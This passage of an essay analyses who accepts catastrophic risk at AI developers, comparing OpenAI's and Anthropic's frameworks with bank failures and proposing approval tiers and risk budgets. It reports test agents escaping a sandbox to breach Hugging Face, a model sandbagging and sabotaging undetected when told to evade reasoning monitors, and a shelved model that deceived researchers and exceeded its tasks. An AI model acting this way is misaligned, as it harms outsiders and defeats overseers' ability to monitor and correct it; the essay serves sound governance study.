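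But the halt lasts only until somebody specifies the safeguards. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive makes the final decision through the usual process. So the same person can accept a risk, change the standard by which the company judges it, and end a halt. The board can reverse any of these decisions, but the chief executive doesn't need its approval first. At Anthropic, the board must approve every change to the policy. Lehman's history suggests that requiring board approval is worthwhile but not enough, since Lehman's directors went along with the higher limit.

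OpenAI also has a special rule for marginal risk. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last requirement makes OpenAI's conditions stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, but nobody more senior or more independent has to agree that OpenAI has met them. The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so marginal risk can affect an ordinary release even if nobody invokes the special rule.

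### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's April 2025 framework no longer fully describes who can accept risk at the company. In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement with California's attorney general as part of reorganizing its business under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The agreement lets the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board require further safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the risk is within OpenAI's own thresholds.

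This is a veto held by directors rather than by staff the chief executive appoints. On paper it is stronger than any power the Long-Term Benefit Trust has in an ordinary case. But the committee can block only what it hears about in time, and the framework provides for "visibility into processes" without requiring anyone to notify the committee before each release. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for evidence, just as any bank's risk committee depends on the bank's staff.

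In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document covers much smaller disasters than that framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model "may be approved" if its residual risk is within acceptable levels. Otherwise, OpenAI does not deploy it without adding enough safeguards. The document does not define acceptable levels in numbers, and it refers to the 2025 framework for the rules on who approves.

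The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the purposes of European law. The new framework also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. That requirement is useful. If UBS had had to write that its super-senior slices were safe unless house prices fell across the United States, someone might have asked how likely a nationwide fall was.

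An employee who looked up the company's decision rules would learn that the chief executive can accept residual risk and that the board can reverse that decision, but not that the committee can halt a release. Neither framework mentions this power, which is the strongest check on both the chief executive and the board.

### A replacement that has not appeared

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to an unreleased OpenAI model's breach of another AI company's systems, those of Hugging Face, and to the possibility that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from December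 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

In Version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. It had not done so when Astra approached that threshold, so the company had to make its most difficult decisions yet under rules it already considered out of date.

In September 2026 OpenAI was still judging Astra against the existing framework's Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of posts on the company's news page, shows no replacement between 7 October and 9 November. Version 2 therefore seems to have stayed in force through the autumn, and it is not known whether the new version will change who decides.

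The staff behind the framework may also have changed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. An advisory group that has little evidence can give only weak advice, whatever the framework entitles it to do.

The table sets out the powers at the two companies:

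| Power | Anthropic, ordinary case | Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Internal experts and, usually, outside specialists | The same | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO, if the board and the Trust approve | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Veto | Either executive, by withholding approval | Either executive, the board or the Trust | Safety and Security Committee, under the California agreement |
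| Reverse | No express power in the policy | No express power in the policy | Board |
| Right to know | Board and Trust, promptly after approval | Board and Trust, before approving | Safety and Security Committee, which can also demand reports |

Where the table lists no power to step in, someone may still be able to. Anthropic's board, for example, can overrule or replace the chief executive, as any company's board can. But a director will find it easier to reverse a particular release if a written rule provides for it, because otherwise the attempt amounts to a vote of no confidence in the chief executive.

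### Other developers

Other developers have published shorter rules. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executives in charge of its AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a model with dangerous abilities. They work from a written recommendation, which must argue that the benefits outweigh the residual risk.

Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta built marginal risk into its definition of the most serious category, which covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model arguably falls outside that category. Staff therefore make the comparison with competitors when they classify the model, before anyone asks whether to accept the risk, and a senior person is less likely to notice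 it.

Google DeepMind leaves this decision to internal bodies instead of named executives. Its September 2025 framework allows the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds only after the appropriate corporate governance function finds the case for the model's safety adequate. A group decision may be better informed than one person's, but it also makes it easier for executives to hide behind the group, as the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found they had done in British banks.

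G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees its most advanced models. Despite its name, it is a committee of managers, including the general counsel and the heads of responsible AI and technology risk. None of those posts depends directly on sales, so the committee is more like a bank's second line of risk and compliance staff than its board of directors.

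xAI's framework of 2025 provides for risk owners in areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They are responsible for reducing those risks. If xAI's staff assume that this includes accepting whatever risk remains, the company has decentralized the acceptance of catastrophic risk without ever having chosen to.

### Scoring the documents

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A developer that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. Campos and Papadatos, who worked on the paper, had proposed their own risk management framework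 earlier that year, so the low scores partly reflect how far companies are from one particular approach. But one of the main gaps, the near-absence of any numerical risk tolerance, exists whichever approach one prefers.

The governance criteria include whether a developer names an owner for each major risk, has a risk committee of managers and sets out how it makes go/no-go decisions. Under its current policy, OpenAI has a standing committee of managers, the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's current policy relies on experts and reviewers but does not make them a permanent body. Both companies identify who makes the final decision. Neither published policy assigns a separate owner to each major risk, although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) answers for its policy as a whole.

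Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the company replaced its policy two months later. The new Risk Reports must assess overall risk as well as each threat separately, which fills a gap Ziosi and colleagues found in many developers' policies. The Trust also has new powers. But Anthropic no longer promises to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what competitors do. A reviewer would probably raise the score if they cared most about procedure and lower it if they cared most about firm limits.

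These scores measure a developer's published rules rather than its conduct. A developer may follow better rules than it publishes, or its chief executive may ignore the published ones. In 2006 UBS could have shown a reviewer that its board set the bank's risk capacity, that it had a chain of delegated limits, and that an officer could veto single transactions. It would have scored well on all three of those governance questions while its CDO desk was building a position that the main risk reports left out.

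## What happened when AI developers had to decide

A board's last resort for overruling a chief executive is to dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, but the company reinstated him four days later.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The board announced on 17 November that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. After employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, he came back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about safety (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

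This episode shows some of the limits of a board's formal power, though not whether a board would stop a dangerous model. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors, who wanted him back. Directors who tried to remove a chief executive over a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe would face the same pressure, and many employees might think the risk acceptable.

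A board with a specific, documented safety objection might win more support than the 2023 board did. It could also make a smaller demand, such as delaying a release. Employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a three-month delay, so the power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has to halt a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the person who approved it.

### Tests that nobody was monitoring

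OpenAI faced its hardest decisions in the summer of 2026, while testing whether its models could attack computer systems by themselves. In one test, agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) were supposed to turn known software flaws into working attacks inside a sealed environment. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counts at least three such escapes in three weeks, in tests with deliberately lowered safeguards.

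OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly its largest training runs and internal use of its best models, and had not monitored some other runs in which models could use tools. UBS made a similar mistake when it left its super-senior slices out of its main risk reports because it had classified them as safe.

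OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products used at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. It is not publicly known who approved weaker safeguards for the tests. If the testing team did, OpenAI had let a unit accept a serious risk to outsiders without any fixed limit, and probably without anyone thinking of it as a risk decision.

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

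### The August slowdown

One of those models was Astra, which had played no part in the breach. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called Astra's delay possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

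OpenAI was right to require evidence that Astra was below the threshold, and to act when it could not produce that evidence. JPMorgan's staff, by contrast, dismissed an alarming estimate because they could not believe it.

The slowdown was milder than the framework seems to require on a quick reading. OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until the company had specified standards for safeguards. In August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and some training and testing continued. OpenAI may have treated those requirements as the missing standards, in which case the halt ended almost as soon as it began. Or it may have thought the rule did not fully apply because Astra had only possibly reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown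 as what the framework required, but whether it was depends on who interprets the rule.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 framework, had pointed out that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI did not update the framework in time, so it had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release. A bank would have the same problem if it set a trading desk's limit after the desk had built its position, because everyone would know how high the limit had to be for the desk to keep the position.

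The new monitoring rules were better designed. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty is now supposed to stop the work, whereas at Credit Suisse uncertainty about Archegos let the trading continue. Fairly junior people can stop the work even though they can't approve the risk. False alarms will waste some research time, but another breach would be much worse. The monitoring itself uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

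OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company restarted it after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but has not said who judged that they were enough.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, having earlier said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, describes the tests in detail.

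Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it may have learned about some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The company's own experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

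The security company Irregular, an outside tester, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 real-world challenges in Irregular's hardest category, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious flaws in phones, browsers and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. OpenAI could have cited those failures to avoid the Critical label, but it relied on its own experts' more alarming results. This is good evidence that it did not distort the measurement to suit the release.

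### What OpenAI accepted by releasing it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after first saying the model might be Critical. The company had a strong commercial reason to release it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw selling its models for defence against cyberattacks as a crucial source of revenue.

OpenAI compromised by releasing Astra to everyone but giving ordinary users a version that blocked most advanced cybersecurity work. When OpenAI asked that version to write sample attacks, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real, it completed 2.4% of the tasks. With Daybreak Blue, the access OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders, Astra completed 92%. With that same access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, which included work outside the programme's scope.

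Much of the risk therefore depends on who gets Daybreak Blue. Whoever vets the customers makes a small risk decision each time, like a trader working within a limit. If the sales staff had much influence over the vetting, OpenAI would have let the people who earn revenue from a catastrophic risk decide whether to accept part of it. It is not clear how much influence they have.

The evidence on the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If an attacker tried 20 tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 83% of the time. An attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's other filters, so 83% is not the chance of a successful attack, but it shows how much depends on them.

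OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave as the agents had at Hugging Face. It gave models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

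The most worrying finding, acknowledged in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), was that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to misbehave. When researchers told Astra to evade them, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. Transformer quotes the system card as saying that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks it disliked.

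OpenAI answered that monitoring is only a second layer of protection and that Astra was better behaved to begin with. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol. That is a reasonable argument, but a model that is better at hiding its reasoning would probably also trigger fewer warnings. Somebody had to choose between those two explanations, and a figure such as one in 10,000 would conceal that kind of judgment. OpenAI did not publish such a figure, but concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

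### Who decided to release Astra

The system card comes close to naming the decision-maker. It summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. This matches the framework's procedure.

The full report is not public, partly because it could help attackers. That justifies withholding the technical details, but not the advice. The system card does not reveal whether the advisory group was unanimous, whether it asked for more time or whether leadership accepted all its conditions. "Leadership" might mean Altman or someone he had chosen. The card could have included the same sentence even if the group had recommended another month of testing and Altman had refused.

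On 1 September the company announced that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release, and said in the same post that a new round of attempts to defeat them was still under way. The testers may have been finishing a routine check, but once a company has announced that a product is safe enough, a tester who finds a problem has to persuade it to reverse its position in public.

OpenAI did consult outsiders. Besides Irregular, the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology, and OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies. The outside testers measured what Astra could do but did not decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

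### A critic joins the committee

On 9 September, six days after the release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is a prominent researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model.

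His estimate covers the whole industry, so we can't compare it with the risk of one release. But someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 4% a year is unlikely to approve a release just because the summary looks reassuring. Nobody with the power to say no at UBS or Citigroup was that skeptical. The banks' experience suggests that a veto is more useful when the person holding it doubts the official measure of the risk.

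Stokel-Walker adds that Christiano observes the commercial company's board meetings but has no vote, and that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, doubts that directors on both boards can ignore the potential profits.

Christiano was careful not to endorse OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee is hard to judge by that standard. It can halt a release, but if it privately persuades the company to delay one, outsiders may never know.

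### The model that stayed on the shelf

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October as a model much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

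This is the clearest public case of an AI developer refusing a risk that it could have accepted. It also shows that test results could lead OpenAI to hold back a model. But the decision was easier than the one about Astra, because commercial and safety reasons both favoured holding the model back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two related models the week before, so it still had a strong product to sell. Businesses also don't want to buy an agent that lies and opens applications without permission. A chief executive who cared only about revenue might therefore have made the same decision.

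OpenAI's statement is consistent with several accounts of what happened inside the company. The advisory group may have recommended against release, and Altman may have agreed. Product managers may have argued for release until Altman overruled them. Or the Safety and Security Committee may have signaled that it would halt the release if nobody else did. If so, this would be the first good evidence that an independent veto works at an AI developer. If Altman made the decision himself, we have learned only that he was cautious on one occasion, and he might be less cautious if a competitor is ahead when the next model is ready.

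We also know about this decision because OpenAI confirmed it. A developer may never announce that it abandoned a dangerous model, or that it released a model against its safety staff's advice. So the public cases show that at least one AI developer has paused and cancelled work at some disadvantage to itself, but not how often developers go ahead when their own experts object.

### Three dismissals in October

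Employees could tell outsiders some of what the companies leave out, if they felt free to. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

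The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that communicating with METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

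Outsiders cannot determine whether OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct, just as they could not determine why HBOS dismissed Paul Moore. A company has to protect secrets, especially about models that can break into computers, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may make its staff more cautious. An employee who isn't sure how much she may tell an outside evaluator now has a strong reason to say less, which would leave the evaluator knowing less about the model.

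The three also had less protection than Walker wanted for a bank's chief risk officer, whose removal he thought should require the board's prior agreement. It is unclear whether anyone independent of OpenAI's management had to agree to these dismissals. The committee that can halt a release depends on staff like these for evidence, so it has good reason to want a say in their dismissal.

### Anthropic after its share sale

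Like OpenAI, Anthropic went ahead with a model that behaved better in tests while the tests became less reliable. In November 2026, it introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often expressed suspicion that it was in a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

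It is unclear whether any of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports relied on marginal risk heavily enough to need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so we do not know whether the trustees have ever had to decide whether to approve a release.

The Trust's power over the board is clearer. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Stokel-Walker reports that the trustees can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

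The prospectus for the share sale does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. Anthropic's policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer in ordinary cases. But the board can change that policy, and since the listing the company has had stock-market investors who may want the board to change it.

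## Proposals and laws on dividing the authority in AI developers

Most proposals for making an AI developer's limits harder to evade borrow ideas from banking, but some of those ideas depend on features of banks that AI developers lack.

### How far the banking comparison carries over

Banks can check their predictions about ordinary loans and trades against the results, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to check theirs against. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers may have to ask experts for probabilities instead, but add that researchers have barely explored the limits of doing this for AI.

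The gap is smaller for tail risks, because banks lack good data on those too. UBS had plenty of mortgage data, but little of it covered a nationwide fall in house prices. Developers also have an advantage in testing, since they can attack their own models thousands of times before release, while a bank cannot stage a housing crash to test its bonds. That advantage shrinks as models get better at recognizing tests.

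A bank can base its risk limits on its capital. If it has $10 billion of capital, its board knows that a $12 billion loss would ruin it. An AI developer cannot use its reserves to decide how much harm it may risk. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, an attack that killed 100,000 people would do about $1.3 trillion of damage. No developer has that much cash, and money could not compensate the dead anyway.

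Banks can also add up their limits, because the limits are in dollars, but capability thresholds have no common unit. If one model has reached a threshold in biology and another has reached one in cybersecurity, nobody can use those two facts to calculate how likely a disaster is. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat thresholds as a signal to stop and others as a signal to add safeguards, and that developers often leave no safety margin for errors in testing.

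The largest American banks have government examiners who read internal reports and can demand changes. AI developers have no equivalent. The potential victims also differ, though only in degree. A bank's shareholders, creditors and depositors chose to deal with it, while taxpayers and people who lost their jobs after 2008 did not. The victims of an engineered disease might never have heard of the company that made the model.

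The number of decisions may be the difference between banks and AI developers that matters most for who should decide. Banks delegated partly because their traders made thousands of decisions a day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. Even OpenAI, which released three models in September 2026, makes few enough release decisions for a board committee to consider each one. The banks' best argument for delegation is therefore weak for releases, but it is much stronger for internal experiments, which are far too numerous for a board to consider. The breach of Hugging Face happened in one of these experiments.

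The lessons from banking that still apply to AI developers are about incentives and information. A team that wants to take a risk should not control how the company measures it, whether in dollars or test scores. A limit does not restrain anyone who can raise it, and a committee that keeps postponing a decision is accepting the risk in the meantime. But a developer cannot let its units accept catastrophic risks and then judge them by the results. It also cannot assume that a board that protects shareholders will protect the public, an assumption that was already doubtful for banks.

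### Three lines in an AI company

In Schuett's version of the three lines model, a project's lead researcher or a product's manager handles its risks day to day. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between two executives, because that can dilute it.

For the second line, he would have large technology companies expand their existing risk teams, which mostly deal with matters such as lawsuits and reputation, instead of creating separate AI teams. He is wary of giving the job to AI safety or ethics teams, whose members rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. But a general risk team may know too little about AI systems to challenge the people who build them. Weak expertise in the second line is one of the model's known failings. Another is that risk staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

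The third line, internal audit, could interview researchers, sit in on their meetings and commission its own attempts to break the safeguards. It would also check whether the three lines were working. Smaller developers would usually have to create this function from scratch.

The evidence for internal audit is slightly better than the evidence for the model as a whole. Schuett cites a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. But UBS's managers also perceived very little risk. Schuett doubts how far findings from other industries apply to AI companies, which do more research and make products that create a broader range of risks.

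Schuett's proposal would mainly give the board better information. The executive who wants the model finished would still manage its risks, and the board would step in if something went wrong. Schuett points out that a board can replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profits before safety, but the first such decision may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Limits that trigger safeguards

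The framework that Campos and colleagues wrote for the nonprofit SaferAI starts with a tolerance for risk, such as a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. The company then works out which safeguards would keep the risk below that level. In one of their examples, if a model scores 60% on a hacking test called Cybench, the company must secure the model to a specified level. If it can't, it must stop development until it can.

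Any two of the risk tolerance, the test score and the safeguards determine the third. If the next model scored 80% and the company wanted to keep the same safeguards, it would have to raise its tolerance openly or show that it had overestimated the risk. Under most current policies, it could declare the safeguards sufficient without doing either.

Campos and colleagues want companies to do this work before the final training run, when nobody is under pressure from a launch date. They also want companies to keep a register that lists each risk, its owner and the residual risk from the company's most dangerous model. The register would make it harder for a safety team and a product team to each assume that the other had dealt with a risk.

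According to Koessler and colleagues, an explicit numerical threshold makes it harder for people to convince themselves that whatever risk they face is acceptable, and makes them more likely to act on an alarming estimate. But someone has to decide how much benefit would justify the harm, how much the company should spend on reducing the risk, and how to treat uncertainty about all of this. These are value judgments, and a safety team has no special authority to make them.

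Because the risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the threshold to inform the release decision but not determine it. This is sensible, but it makes it easy for an executive to cite other considerations and approve a release whose estimated risk is over the threshold. A company could reduce this problem by using the estimate to determine who has to approve the release. An estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten is too unreliable to approve or block a release automatically, but it may be good enough to show that the decision is too serious for a product manager to make.

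### Graver risks, more senior approval

The US military already decides who may accept a risk by how great the risk is. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. These two ratings determine whether the risk is classed as low, medium, serious or high. The manager of a weapons program can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk needs approval from the program executive officer, who oversees several programs, and a high risk needs approval from the acquisition chief for a whole service, such as the Army. Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally agree.

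Suppose a fault in an aircraft could kill its crew. If the chance of this happening over the aircraft's life is one in 200, the risk is high and the acquisition chief decides whether to accept it. If the chance is one in 10,000, the risk is serious and the program executive officer can accept it. Below one in a million, the risk is medium and the program manager can accept it alone.

An AI developer could not copy this directly. The most severe category starts at a single death or $10 million of damage, so the loss of one pilot falls in the same category as the loss of 100,000 civilians. Program managers can also keep the decision about a catastrophic risk for themselves if they can argue that its probability is below one in a million. Engineers may have the data to refute that argument for an aircraft part, but nobody has such data for an AI model.

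The standard's approach to software is more useful. Because past data cannot show how likely a software function is to fail, engineers rate software by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control the software has over the hazard. These ratings determine how thoroughly they must check it. If they skip some of the checks on the most critical software, the development program must either complete them or treat the software as a high risk, which a more senior official must decide whether to accept.

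An AI developer could likewise use severity alone to decide who must approve a release when it has no credible estimate of probability. Any release that could plausibly help someone kill more than 1,000 people would go to the board, however unlikely the product team thought this was. But this rule might soon cover every leading model and every change to its safeguards. A board could consider a few releases a year, but not every adjustment to a filter, so the company would still have to delegate small changes and track how they add up.

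### One budget for every release

Sending serious risks to senior people does not help much if they consider each release on its own. For example, a developer might tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, but let every release use that whole allowance. Ten releases that each independently add that much risk would bring the total to about one in 1,000, ten times the company's stated limit, without anyone breaking a rule. To prevent this, someone has to control how the whole company uses its allowance.

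Campos and colleagues also describe risk tolerance as a budget, which a company can divide among different capabilities. A company could combine this idea with the military's levels of approval. Suppose it divides its yearly allowance of one in 10,000 into 100 points, each worth one in a million:

| Points a decision would use | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | The risk owner, if the budget holder confirms there is room |
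| More than 1, up to 10 | The chief executive and the chief risk officer together |
| More than 10, up to whatever is left | The board |
| More than is left | Nobody in the company |

The company's existing models use 70 of its 100 points. A new model would use 25, so the board may approve it, leaving five. The next model would use 20, so the company cannot release it unless it improves its safeguards or withdraws an older model. The company cannot withdraw a model it has published for download, so that model will keep using points for years.

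The budget holder would have to watch for people who split one decision into several smaller ones. A team could make a nine-point change to a filter in nine one-point steps and never have to ask the executives, much as UBS's desk sought approval one deal at a time. The budget holder would also have to watch for trades between risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that in some industries a company can justify one risk by reducing another at least as much. An AI developer might use better protection against cyberattacks to justify more biological risk, even though the two risks would harm different people.

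Nobody can currently tell a 20-point model from a 200-point one, which is the scheme's weak point. The budget holder could respond by counting each model at the highest risk the safety team cannot rule out. If the team's best estimate is 20 points but it cannot rule out 80, the model would use 80 points of the budget until the team has better evidence. This gives the team a reason to keep testing, but also a reason to sound more confident than it is, so the budget holder would need independent people to check the estimates. The budget holder should also not be someone whose bonus grows with each release.

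Even a well-run budget covers only one company, so the public's total risk still grows with the number of developers.

### Auditing who really decides

A company can adopt all these rules and still let its chief executive decide everything informally. Internal auditors could discover this. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance. A governance audit examines who can approve a release, who can override an objection, and whether warnings reach the board. It is the cheapest and least disruptive of the three because it relies mainly on interviews and documents. Its findings also stay valid the longest because authority within a company seldom changes.

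A governance audit can miss the danger completely. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had written policies for handling security incidents before its 2017 data breach, but it had not fixed a flaw it knew about. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend combining governance audits with tests of whether the protections work.

Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about three between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest additional rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, for example after a release without the required safety approvals. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first saying that it might be Critical, so a rapid review that began on the day of that statement would have finished after the release.

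Choosing who does the audits also involves a compromise. In-house auditors can see the most secret material, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent, but it may hope to sell the company other services, and the company has to trust it with secret material. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists.

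### Whether the company can afford to wait

Sharma (2026) asks in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* whether a safety decision would still stand if the company missed a revenue target. He proposes a test based on authority, money and consequences. The company should specify who can pause a release, what has to change before it resumes and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrides it should record the reasons before the release, so that the chief executive cannot release first and give reasons afterwards.

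The financial part of the test is more original. Before the company approves a launch, its chief financial officer should work out what a 90-day delay would do to its cash, its promises to customers and its staff's pay. If a new model is expected to bring in $15 million a day, and the company has reserved computing power for it at $5 million a day, a 90-day delay would cost up to $1.8 billion. A company with $10 billion in the bank can afford that, but one with $2 billion may not survive it, so its safety officer would find it very hard to use a veto.

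The other proposals concentrate on who may say no and largely ignore what saying no would cost. A cash reserve alone is not enough, since a company can spend it on something else before the delay comes. But a board that has seen the cost of a delay in advance at least knows whether the company can afford its safety rules.

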